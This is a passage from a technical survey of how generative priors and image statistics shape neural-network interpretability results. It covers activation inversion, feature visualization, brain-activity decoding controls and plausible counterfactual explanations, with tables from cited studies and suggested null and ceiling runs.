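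This local version has two serious limits. The first is that a network's activations usually have no noise, so the researcher has to invent a noise variance. As that variance approaches zero, the share for any gain above zero approaches 1, even for a gain of a millionth. The chosen variance reflects how close a match the researcher demands, and it is as arbitrary as the guidance strength. The second limit is that a unit whose output is currently zero has a derivative of zero, even though a larger change to the image might activate it.

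The local version considers only small changes to the original input, so it also misses inputs that are far from the original but have almost the same activations. For example, when Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the top layers for a photograph of a flamingo, they got several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

A more direct test, which needs no formula, is to change one thing in the original input, record the new activations, run the whole method again, and measure how much of the change appears in the reconstruction. This estimates the entries of R for the actual method and prior. Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a test of this kind on brightness. HOG normalizes its values, so it should not contain absolute brightness, but the decoder reproduced brightness very well. When they multiplied the input image by 10 and by 0.1, the reconstruction hardly changed, so the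 decoder must have predicted the usual brightness from the pattern of edges.

### Mapping what the prior added

Medical imaging has a more developed version of this analysis, because a false structure in a scan can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split every image into two parts:

x = G⁺Gx + (I − G⁺G)x

G⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which recovers as much of the image as the measurements allow without any prior. The scanner measures the first part, while the second, called the null component, doesn't affect the measurements. In practice, very small gains can also count as zero, since noise would swamp anything recovered from them. Once the cutoff for small gains is chosen, the split doesn't depend on the prior, unlike the shares in R.

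Bhadra and colleagues then define two hallucination maps. The first compares the measured part of a reconstruction with the pseudoinverse's estimate, and it doesn't require the original. The second subtracts the original's null component from the reconstruction's, which shows where the prior introduced errors. Someone inverting a network's activations can calculate the second map because they have the original, whereas a hospital doesn't have it for a real patient.

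They tested the maps on images reconstructed from simulated MRI scans with two thirds of the measurements missing. One reconstruction method used a network trained on 2,500 scans of adult brains, one used a smoothness penalty, and one used the untrained convolutional network of the deep image prior. In the regions that the second map flagged, the trained network's median similarity to the original was 0.84 for new adult scans, compared with 0.71 for the smoothness penalty and 0.73 for the deep image prior. For scans of children from an epilepsy dataset, the figures were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.76, so the trained network had lost its advantage. It also added false structures that the other methods did not produce.

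All three reconstructions of an adult scan contained the same false structure, which the map did not flag because the structure came from errors in the measurements. An ordinary map of the differences from the original would have mixed the two kinds of error. For a neural network, the two can be separated only locally, with the limits described above.

### How little of a brain recording is enough

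The clearest measurement of a generator's contribution comes from research on human brains rather than artificial networks. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain, and several methods turn these recordings into impressive reconstructions of the photographs people were looking at. In *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025) point out that most studies use different image generators, so a better picture may reflect a better generator. For their main comparison, they left out the generator and scored the image features predicted from the brain data.

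In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the generator but limited the information that reached it. One method they tested, BrainDiffuser, predicts image features from about 14,000 voxels in the visual cortex, and a diffusion model turns those features into a picture. They inserted a bottleneck, a linear map that compresses the voxels into fewer numbers, and trained the system to predict the image features from those numbers alone. They repeated this at different bottleneck sizes to get a curve of image quality against size.

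They also measured a floor by training the system on random numbers instead of brain data, so that its images reflected only the prior. They measured a ceiling by giving the generator the true features of each photograph. The table shows both, along with how much of BrainDiffuser's original performance remained with a bottleneck of 50 numbers.

| Measure | Floor | Ceiling | Performance kept with 50 numbers |
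|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (perceptual similarity) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |
| CLIP similarity (mostly content) | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| Structural similarity | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |

The method used even less information than the 50 numbers suggest, because about 16 dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the original recordings. Brightness, contrast and the amount of edges were available from very small bottlenecks, while information about the type of object kept increasing as the bottleneck grew. Larger bottlenecks relied on the same parts of the early visual cortex as smaller ones.

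The result shows that these methods need only a coarse summary of the recording, so much of the fine detail in the pictures has to come from the generator. This doesn't mean the brain contributed almost nothing. If each of 16 numbers had only ten distinguishable levels, together they could still pick out one image among 10^16. Each number can also combine thousands of voxels, which averages out some of their noise.

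The curve is less useful when a method is barely better than its floor. Mayo and colleagues also tested a method that reconstructs language from fMRI. With a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers, it kept between 20% and 50% of its performance on three measures of text similarity, but the full method scored so close to random output that the bottleneck could not lower its scores much. Methods that recover text from a language model's activations can have the same problem.

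### Convincing images from shuffled brain data

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two of the methods that Mayo and colleagues tested, BrainDiffuser and one by Takagi and Nishimoto. Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five images for each photograph and presented the one most similar to it. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test photographs, independently of the other voxels, which should remove all information about what the person saw. Choosing the best of five images generated from the shuffled data still gave convincing results.

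The test photographs, which came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, help explain this. The dataset's captions fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and the training photographs cover the same groups. If five independent draws came from 40 equally common groups, at least one would match the photograph's group 12% of the time, which is often enough to supply a few good examples for a figure.

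The step from voxels to image features has its own prior. Both methods use a penalized linear regression, whose prediction for a new recording is always a weighted sum of the training photographs' features, so it can't leave the space those features span. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole group, such as skiing, from the training data, the predictions for skiing photographs moved towards other groups. Often, none of the predictions for a removed group could be assigned to the correct group.

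A popular score did not reveal this failure. It measures whether a prediction is more similar to the correct photograph than to another one picked at random, and the predictions often beat chance even when the correct group was missing from the training data. On a second dataset, with different categories for training and testing, both methods did much worse. They turned simple geometric shapes into realistic scenes. An older method that matches the activations of an image classifier did well on both datasets.

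These results may also partly explain why a bottleneck of 50 numbers was enough in BrainBits, which used the same photographs. Telling 40 groups apart doesn't take many dimensions, and a more varied set of photographs might need a larger bottleneck.

Researchers have begun to report such controls themselves. Li, Jiang and colleagues (*Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*, 2026) reconstruct photographs from EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. To set the floor, they shuffled the predicted features among 200 test photographs and scored each resulting image against the photograph it should have shown. For one of their ceilings, they gave the generator the true content features and layout. The last column below is (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

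| Measure | Floor | From EEG | Ceiling | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.112 | 0.277 | 0.887 | 21% |
| Structural similarity | 0.400 | 0.454 | 0.684 | 19% |
| Choosing the right photograph of two (CLIP) | 0.491 | 0.830 | 1.000 | 67% |

The shares are approximate because the ceiling comes from a slightly different generator setting. The third measure is the lenient kind that Shirakawa and colleagues criticized, so 67% probably overstates how well the method works.

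Four earlier methods scored between 0.336 and 0.366 on structural similarity, below the new method's floor of 0.400, so the new method's pictures of the wrong photograph scored higher than the older methods' pictures of the right one. Much of its lead on this measure therefore does not come from the brain data. A fair ceiling has to use the true values of everything the method predicts. With the true content features but no layout, the generator reached only 0.443, which is less than the 0.454 from EEG.

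### Hardly any prior

A natural-looking reconstruction doesn't show how many unnatural images would have produced the same activations. To see those images, the researcher has to weaken the prior. When Mahendran and Vedaldi cut the weight of their penalties for the last layer to a hundredth of their preferred value, the average error in matching the activations fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the resulting images barely resembled photographs.

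Vision scientists call two stimuli metamers if they differ physically but look the same to a person. Model metamers, which Feather and colleagues studied in 2023, are inputs that differ but produce nearly the same activations in a model. When generated with little added prior, they show what the model ignores. If a flamingo and a patch of coloured static produce nearly identical activations in a layer, that layer ignores most of what makes a flamingo recognizable to a person. A search using a strong generator would not have produced the static, and the layer would have seemed to represent a whole bird. Metamers are a poor guide to what the original input looked like, and they still depend on where the search started.

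Li and colleagues inverted the same features with three priors of increasing strength: none beyond the pixel search, an untrained convolutional network, and a diffusion model trained on photographs. The stronger priors made the images more natural but sometimes changed the object's identity, pose or position. In one case, inverting features predicted from EEG produced a dalmatian with stripes, which remained under the stronger priors. Real dalmatians have spots, so the stripes probably came from the predicted features, not the generator. The examples cover only four photographs, which the researchers selected partly because a separate reference method had inverted them well, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happens.

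### What to run

The first step is to measure the baseline score the method gets without the right activations. This null run pairs each input with another input's activations, runs the complete method on those activations, and scores each reconstruction against the input in its pair. It has to include any selection step, so if the real method shows the best of five reconstructions, the null run must do the same. In both runs, the choice of which reconstruction to show should not depend on the original input.

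The ceiling comes from encoding the original image in whatever form the generator or decoder accepts and having it redraw the image from that encoding. If the result looks poor, a poor reconstruction from the activations is not evidence that they lack information. The report should give the floor and ceiling next to the real score and state whether any percentage subtracts the floor.

If the score is clearly above the floor, you can measure a bottleneck curve. To do this, you compress the activations to, say, 1, 5, 20, 50 and 200 numbers, retrain the rest of the method for each size, and plot the share of the range that it reaches. If the curve flattens at 20, the method is using at most about 20 quantities from the activations, and details that these can't specify come from the prior.

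The next step is to make ten or so reconstructions from one set of activations, with different starting points and preferably with more than one prior. The researcher then passes each one back through the model under study and discards those whose activations differ from the recorded ones by more than a limit set in advance. The activations do not determine the details that vary among the remaining reconstructions.

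Details that all the reconstructions share could still come from the prior, like the green grass that the decoder added to greyscale features. A researcher can check a detail by editing it in the original image, for instance turning the grass purple, and running the method again. If the new reconstruction has purple grass, the colour was in the activations.

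## Checking images made by activation maximization

Activation maximization searches for an image that activates a unit. Many different images can do that, so there is no original to check the output against. Researchers have tried many priors to make these images legible, and each adds something different to the result.

### Penalties on pixels

One of the weakest priors penalizes the pixel norm, the sum of the squared pixel values after subtracting an average image. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a Gaussian prior. At each step, the search shrinks every pixel slightly and then adds the gradient:

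new pixel = (1 − λ) × old pixel + gradient

With an L2 penalty of strength λ, a pixel whose gradient stays at g settles at g/λ. Doubling λ halves the contrast, and regions that don't affect the unit fade to the average image. Scrambling the pixels leaves the norm unchanged, so the penalty has no effect on how they are arranged. It makes a noisy image fainter but no less noisy.

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of 100 pixels that alternates between black (0) and white (1) has a total variation of 99, while a row that is black on the left and white on the right has a total variation of 1. The search therefore favours broad patches. If a unit responds to fine stripes, the picture may show wide stripes or flat colour instead.

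Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, and the blurs accumulate. A hundred blurs with a standard deviation of half a pixel are equivalent to one with a standard deviation of five pixels, so fine detail survives only where the gradient keeps restoring it. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) object in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that these smoothing methods also remove genuine detail, such as edges. Blurring the gradient instead removes less detail, because detail can still build up if the gradient consistently favours it. Jitter, the random shifting used in *Feature Visualization*, removes patterns that small movements disrupt.

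None of these priors could produce an image of a pepper without the network. They mostly remove things from the image, so the main risk is that they hide something the unit responds to.

### Statistics borrowed from photographs

The Fourier parametrization in *Feature Visualization* builds an image from waves, and it worked well on older networks. Fel and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, and made ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes. On average, the pictures contained much more fine detail than photographs do.

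The paper's own method, MACO, uses a stricter prior. Each wave in the image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over the ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so the search can still produce recognizable shapes.

The fixed magnitudes also determine how similar pixels are, on average, at any given distance and direction from each other. Every MACO picture, whichever unit it is for, therefore has the same overall contrast and balance of coarse and fine texture. MACO can't show a blank wall, even if that is what a unit responds to most. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

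MACO also crops the image randomly and adds noise at each step, which lowers the activation it can reach. For one transformer, the average class score was about 5 with these changes and 11.7 without them, but the images made without them looked less like photographs.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. For a class unit, the references are random photographs of that class. For a unit in a middle layer, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.

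The references can contribute content that the unit ignores. If a unit detects beaks and most of its reference patches include grass, the picture may include grass too. For middle-layer units, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Their standard method for class units omits this step and matches only layers before the class unit. Randomizing the class unit's own weights should therefore leave its picture unchanged, which would be a clear failure in a null run.

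The usual objection to image generators, which Görgün and colleagues share, therefore applies to their reference photographs too.

### Generators

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) tried several versions of the generator behind the realistic bell pepper, each trained on a different layer of CaffeNet. The pictures typically contained repeated fragments when the generator was trained on an early layer, and showed whole objects when it was trained on a later one. The network under study was the same each time, so the layout of the picture depended on the choice of generator. The researchers chose the generator whose pictures looked best.

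They did test whether the coherent layout came from the generator, using the same method as for the colours. They trained networks on 2,000 classes, half with ordinary photographs and half with altered copies. For one network they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, and for another they blurred them. The pictures generated for the altered classes showed cut-up or washed-out objects.

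As with the swapped colours, these oddities probably come from the network. The test is weaker evidence about a unit that doesn't respond to layout, because the generator would supply its usual layout, a whole object. The generator was also poor at human and animal faces, so a unit may respond to faces even if its picture has no clear face. The pictures got worse as the network under study became less like CaffeNet, so it is risky to compare networks by their pictures.

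Diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, start from random noise and remove a little at each step. Zhou and colleagues guide this process with a feature from DINOv3, a recent image network. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished image, and the program shifts the current image in the direction that would raise the feature's activation on that prediction. This only approximates the tilted distribution, since nobody can calculate the exact shift in practice. The program also turns the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap.

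Suppose a generator produces only faces, and the unit responds to tennis balls. With exact tilting, every picture would be a face, perhaps a round one or one with yellowish skin. A reader who saw only these pictures would conclude that the unit detects faces. Approximate guidance might push some images out of the generator's normal range, but those images would probably look unrealistic.

The starting image can also act as a prior. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) studied a diffusion model rather than using one as a tool. They started from an image that the model had generated while they artificially strengthened the feature they were studying. Every search they tried without such a starting image produced noise. One feature gave clear human figures at two of the three stages of image generation they examined. At the third, where the activation was weakest,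 it gave plain images that resembled the starting image and, on their own, revealed little about the feature.

### Comparing methods at the same activation

Zhou and colleagues compared guided diffusion, MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen features. They adjusted each method until its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activated it most. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that strongly activate the feature.

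Four people then rated sets of four pictures without knowing which method had made them. A score of 1 meant they saw no shared concept, and 4 meant the concept was very clear.

| Method | Average activation | Image quality (QualiCLIP) | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.423 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.326 | 1.79 |
| Guided diffusion | 16.2 | 0.579 | 2.88 |

The ratings here are averages over all four people. The paper's summary gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which match the averages over only the first three people. Guided diffusion comes first either way, but its lead varies by rater. One person gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. Two AI raters also preferred guided diffusion.

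When Zhou and colleagues swapped in the diffusion model trained only on faces, the quality score fell from 0.579 to 0.479, which they describe as a noticeable drop. On a second quality measure, the two diffusion models were almost equal (6.78 and 6.74). Although a prior trained only on faces is plainly unsuitable for most of the features, its score of 0.479 is still higher than that of MACO, which has no generator.

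### Why image quality is the wrong measure

An image-quality score depends only on the picture, so pictures from an unguided diffusion model should score well even though the unit contributed nothing to them. Fel and colleagues left generators out of their comparison because, they point out, a learned prior will inevitably do better on realism by forcing the pictures to resemble natural images.

The human ratings have a similar weakness. The raters judged whether four pictures shared a clear concept, but they couldn't check whether the unit responds to that concept. A broken program that returned four pictures of tennis balls for every unit would get the highest rating. Showing raters the photographs that most strongly activate the unit helps only if the method hasn't already used those photographs. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people how well the pictures matched photographs that strongly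 activate the unit. VITAL scored much higher than MACO, but VITAL builds its pictures from the statistics of such photographs.

Zhou and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they used the same guided diffusion, and so the same prior, to make images for 100 individual units and 100 features from a learned dictionary. The language model GPT-5.4 rated the clarity of the images, giving the units an average of 2.24 and the features 2.90. It rated 28% of the units and 74% of the features above 2.5. Since the prior was fixed, the difference probably reflects the units and features themselves. But the ratings come from one AI rater and don't measure whether the images are correct.

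High activation also doesn't show how much of a picture comes from the model, because pictures with nearly the same activation can show quite different things. Zhou and colleagues combined the usual guidance with guidance towards a text description of a great white shark. In four resulting pictures, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the match with the text rose from 4 to 41, and the content changed markedly. They present this as a warning about mixing a second goal into an explanation. It is also an example of changing the prior, because the extra factor in the formula, exp(η × match with the text), doesn't involve the unit.

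### Can people predict what the unit will do?

A more useful test is whether the pictures help people predict the unit's response to new photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures that activated part of a network very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. The participants then had to choose which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

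People were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures made by the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, and did little better than guessing without any pictures to learn from. The synthetic pictures must therefore contain real information about the network, which could not have been learned from a realism score. But with natural photographs as examples, people were right 92% of the time and answered faster and more confidently. When they saw only one example instead of eighteen, they were right about 65% of the time with synthetic pictures and 73% with photographs. Experts did no better than other people.

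The natural photographs may seem to have an unfair advantage, because the test used photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but it limits the result to natural images. The task was also deliberately easy, since the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the activation range. The first experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 confirmed the main result and found a wider gap, 72% against 91%.

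Fel and colleagues ran a harder test with 174 people. Participants saw the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different part each time, and judged which version would activate the unit more. They couldn't succeed by recognizing the type of photograph alone, because it was the same in both versions. People who saw MACO pictures did better than those who saw pictures made by the older recipe. The older pictures did not significantly improve performance compared with seeing no pictures. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL did best in a later study with a similar design.

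So a stronger prior can make pictures more useful. However, Fel and colleagues compared synthetic pictures only with each other and with no pictures, so their study doesn't show whether MACO's pictures are as useful as ordinary photographs. It also used only class units, for which a recognizable object is usually the right answer. This gives a prior that favours recognizable objects an advantage it might not have for units in the middle layers.

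None of these studies included the most relevant null run, which would show people images made for a different unit. If people still did better than guessing, some of the benefit would have to come from something other than the unit being tested.

### What a maximum can and can't guarantee

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a network processes synthetic images in the same way as photographs. They made images to activate the class units of Inception V1, an image classifier, and compared the activations these images and photographs produced throughout the network. In the first two thirds of the layers, a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of other things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

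A network can therefore process a synthetic picture and a photograph differently and still reach the same answer. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic pictures don't explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion seems too strong, since the pictures helped Borowski's participants, but the difference in processing is a good reason not to treat such a picture as a typical input. Pictures made with a generator would probably do better on this test, partly because the generator adds the legs, ears and background that photographs have, whether or not the unit responds to them.

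The researchers also showed that someone can manipulate these pictures. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures. The unit being visualized still responds to photographs as before, but when the input is synthetic, it responds to a pattern the researchers chose, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made the pictures for all 512 units in a layer look nearly identical without changing the accuracy. An auditor who didn't train the network therefore can't rely on such pictures alone.

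They then proved a more general result. Suppose a unit's input is a single number from 0 to 1, and its activation rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling as the input increases. The activation could jump to nearly 1 straight away, or stay near 0 until the input reaches 0.99. The inputs with the lowest and highest activations are the same in both cases, so knowing them doesn't determine the activation at an input of 0.5. Guessing an activation of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, while any other guess could be.

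Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing the two extreme inputs guarantees nothing better than this guess for neural networks in general, or even for several much simpler kinds of function. They get a full guarantee only in trivial cases, such as a linear function of one input. This is a worst-case result, and a trained network may be much easier to predict. But more realistic pictures of the maximum won't remove the problem, because they still don't show how the function behaves on other inputs.

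### Vary the strength and the prior

An audit can start by collecting pictures at several activation levels instead of one. In an example from Zhou and colleagues that seems to involve tennis, the pictures at low activations mostly contained green surfaces and white lines, as on a court. At high activations, they consistently contained a ball but the surroundings varied more, so someone who looked only at those pictures would have missed the court.

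Measuring how much the pictures differ from unguided ones also helps. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, Zhou and colleagues compared batches of 2,000 pictures using the kernel inception distance (KID), which is larger when two sets of images differ more.

| Pictures | Average activation | KID from unguided pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A second unguided batch | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Weak guidance | 6.17 | 29.7 |
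| Medium guidance | 10.28 | 49.5 |
| Strong guidance | 16.17 | 64.7 |

The first row compares two unguided batches, so it gives the distance expected by chance. Guidance clearly changed the pictures by more than that. But the distance would also rise if the pictures became damaged or all started to look alike, so it can't show that they changed in the right direction.

The same idea works for language models, where the input is a prompt and a natural prior is fluency, measured by the probability a language model assigns to each word. Thompson and colleagues searched in 2024 for prompts that combine high activation with high fluency. This gives a frontier, the highest activation found at each level of fluency, which is a sensitivity analysis. If ordinary sentences activate a feature almost as strongly as the best gibberish, requiring fluency loses little. If activation falls sharply as fluency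 rises, the feature's strongest inputs lie outside ordinary text, and a fluent prompt can't represent them.

A frontier varies only the strength of the prior, so the next step is to compare different priors at the same activation. MACO is useful alongside generators and a smoothness penalty because it has different weaknesses. It is also informative when a method fails to reach the target activation. Zhou and colleagues tried a method limited to prompts made of ordinary words, and it reached an activation of only 1.4 for one feature, while the other methods reached about 15. Its pictures looked plausible, so nobody could have known from the pictures alone that they had little to do with the feature.

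### Count what the guidance adds

An element can be common in the pictures simply because the generator often draws it. One can correct for this by counting how often the element appears with and without guidance and comparing the odds. This made-up example uses a generator of outdoor scenes.

| Element | Unguided pictures | Guided pictures | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 55% | 60% | 1.2 |
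| Net | 2% | 20% | 12 |
| Ball | 1% | 30% | 42 |

Guidance raised the odds of the ball far more than the odds of grass, even though grass appears in most of the guided pictures and the ball in fewer than a third. Grass was almost as common before guidance. The last column gives the factor by which guidance multiplies an element's odds. For an exact tilt, this factor equals the average of exp(βs) over the generator's pictures that contain the element, divided by the average over those that don't, so it doesn't depend on how often the generator draws the element.

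The generator's tendency to draw certain things together does not cancel out. If its training photographs usually show tennis balls near nets, guidance towards balls will also produce more nets. The numbers are also unreliable for rare elements. With 100 unguided pictures, 1% is a single picture, so estimating the factor for the ball would take thousands.

### Compare with photographs, then edit them

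A natural check is to look at the photographs that activate the unit most, and Borowski's results suggest that these often explain the unit better than the synthetic images do. But choosing photographs from a dataset also imposes a prior. The dataset may not contain what the unit responds to most, and a photograph doesn't show which of its contents matter. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, the unit may respond to the mower, the grass or both. Nguyen and colleagues note that the top nine photographs may represent only one of several things that the unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues point out that photographs are also vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

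Synthetic images sometimes reveal a pattern that would be hard to notice from the dataset images alone. For one feature, Szokalski and Modrzejewski generated images of coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset images that activated it had no object or texture in common, only a diagonal composition.

The photographs and the synthetic pictures may also share a bias. MACO takes its Fourier magnitudes from ImageNet, VITAL uses ImageNet photographs as references, and Zhou and colleagues' main diffusion model was trained on ImageNet. If the most strongly activating photographs also come from ImageNet, they and the pictures from all three methods may show grass because ImageNet contains a lot of it. At least one comparison should therefore use photographs from another dataset.

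The elements worth testing are those that appear under every prior and that guidance makes much more common. Researchers can test them by editing real photographs and measuring the unit's activation directly. In the tennis example, suppose the unit's average activation is 8 on photographs with both a ball and a net. Erasing the ball lowers it to 2, but erasing the net lowers it only to 7.6. Erasing an equally large piece of background lowers it to 7.7, so the small drop for the net probably comes from the editing itself.

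One can also paste a tennis ball into photographs that don't have one, such as a photograph of an empty court and one of a kitchen. If the activation rises on the court but not in the kitchen, the unit might respond only when both a ball and a court are present, and "detects tennis balls" is too simple a label. The generator's images might never have shown this, because it would rarely draw a tennis ball in a kitchen.

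## Checking explanations confined to realistic inputs

A researcher can have a program search for an edit to a photograph instead of choosing one by hand. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that changes the model's decision. If a model rejects someone's loan application, the explanation might be a 10% cut in monthly spending. For an image, it is an altered copy that the model classifies differently.

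The smallest change that flips an image classifier's answer usually doesn't help a person understand the classifier, because faint noise is often enough. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) shows a handwritten 9 turned into a 7 in three ways. One result was almost identical to the original, one looked like a 9 with interference, and one, made with a generator, looked like a real 7. The network was very confident that each was a 7, so the flip alone doesn't show which image explains the network best.

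### Keeping the changed input realistic

Most methods therefore impose a manifold constraint, which allows only inputs on or near the data manifold, the set of inputs that real data could contain. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes this set as what a few hidden variables can produce. For example, *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial images of a square on a plain background. Four numbers determine each image: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. An image can therefore change in only four independent ways while staying on the manifold, however many pixels it has.

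Nobody has such a list for real photographs, so methods approximate the manifold in one of these ways.

- **A density threshold.** Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, fit a mixture of bell curves to the training examples of the target class. They accept only candidates whose estimated density is at least δ (delta), which they set to the median density of those examples.
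- **An autoencoder.** This network compresses an input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. It learned from real data and tends to rebuild strange inputs badly, so a method can penalize the rebuilding error. Alternatively, the method searches only over the compressed numbers, and every candidate is then something the network can draw.
- **A diffusion model.** The program adds noise to the original until the fine detail is gone, then removes it step by step while the classifier's gradient steers the image towards the target class. The rough layout survives, and the generator redraws the rest. *CounterFlow* (2026) uses a related kind of generator that learns what each class looks like.

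### When the explanation stops depending on the model

Artelt and Hammer define a plausible counterfactual for an input x as the closest x′ for which

h(x′) = target class, and p(x′, target class) ≥ δ

Here h is the classifier, and p is the true density of inputs with that label. Suppose that the classes don't overlap and that h is right wherever p is above zero. Any x′ that meets the second condition then belongs to the target class, so h labels it correctly and the first condition also holds. Dropping the first condition removes h from the problem. Every error-free classifier therefore has the same plausible counterfactuals, and one could compute them without running any classifier.

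In a made-up example, half of a skin clinic's photographs show benign moles up to 4 mm wide. The other half show malignant moles, whose density by width rises linearly from zero at 6 mm to 0.25 at 8 mm, then falls linearly to zero at 10 mm. With δ = 0.125, only malignant moles between 7 and 9 mm wide count as plausible. The table gives the counterfactual for a 3 mm benign mole under four classifiers, each of which labels moles malignant at or above a set width.

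| Malignant from | Malignant moles missed | Counterfactual, no constraint | Plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 mm | 0% | 4.5 mm | 7 mm |
| 5.5 mm | 0% | 5.5 mm | 7 mm |
| 6.8 mm | 8% | 6.8 mm | 7 mm |
| 7.5 mm | 28% | 7.5 mm | 7.5 mm |

The 7 mm comes entirely from the data and δ. If δ were 0.05, the first two classifiers would both get 6.4 mm.

The third classifier makes errors and still gets 7 mm. Artelt and Hammer prove a second version of the result that covers this case. It requires the classifier to be right only about the original input and the nearest sufficiently typical example of each other class. This version matters more in practice because two bell-shaped classes always overlap a little, so no classifier can separate them perfectly. The explanation begins to depend on the classifier only when the classifier gets typical examples wrong, as in the last row.

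Suppose the clinic lays a ruler next to every malignant mole and never next to a benign one. One classifier measures the mole, and another only checks for a ruler. Both are always right, so both get the same plausible counterfactual, a 7 mm mole with a ruler. Without the constraint to realistic inputs, the ruler classifier's counterfactual would have been the original small mole with a ruler added, which would show an auditor that the classifier relies on the ruler.

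Artelt and Hammer also compared explanations of two real classifiers, a softmax regression and a decision tree, on handwritten digits. Without the density threshold, the two classifiers' explanations were different images, most of which still looked like the original digit. With the threshold, the images were nearly identical and looked like the target digit. Artelt and Hammer also cite the similar median distances from the original (110 and 115), but this is weaker evidence because the distances were almost equal without the threshold too (both about 37). On wine data, the distances with the threshold were 50 and 67, so the choice of classifier probably still mattered there.

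In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) edited brain scans without using the classifier they later tested on them. They trained a generator on scans with and without tumours. It separates what the two groups share from what is specific to one of them, and swaps only the specific part. Adding a tumour this way flipped the classifier's decision 95% of the time, compared with 91% to 98% for three methods that follow the classifier's gradient. Removing a tumour flipped it 91% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those methods.

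He and Gori see independence from the classifier as an advantage, since the edits can't pick up the classifier's shortcuts. That makes sense for showing what tumours look like, but it makes the edits unsuitable for finding out whether the classifier has shortcuts. A high flip rate is no evidence that an explanation reflects the classifier.

### Following what the model has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a counterfactual should be typical of what the model has learned about the target class, whether or not that matches real data. To estimate this, they treat the classifier as if it were a generator:

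p_model(x | target class) ∝ exp(score for the target class)

The score is the classifier's raw output before it becomes a probability, and its negative is called the energy. To draw samples, the program starts from a random input and repeats

new x = x − (ε²/2) × gradient of the energy + ε × random noise

where ε (epsilon) sets the step size. The gradient pulls x towards high scores, and the noise keeps the samples from all ending up at the same peak.

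A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from inputs sampled from the model, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class. The paper's method, ECCCo, looks for a counterfactual that has low energy and low predictive uncertainty and is close to the original. The table compares it with two other methods on Californian housing data (lower is better). One group of networks had learned only to classify, and the other had also learned to generate realistic data.

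| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify only | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | Autoencoder search | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | Closest change | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Classify and generate | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | Autoencoder search | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | Closest change | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the networks that only classify, the autoencoder's realistic counterfactuals were further from what the networks had apparently learned. For the other networks, this conflict between realism and faithfulness to the model mostly disappeared. An implausible counterfactual from ECCCo may therefore be a sign of a problem in the model that a generator would have hidden.

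The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because ECCCo minimizes an energy closely related to the score used to evaluate it. The differences on handwritten digits were also tiny, with scores of 0.243 and 0.248 for a simple network.

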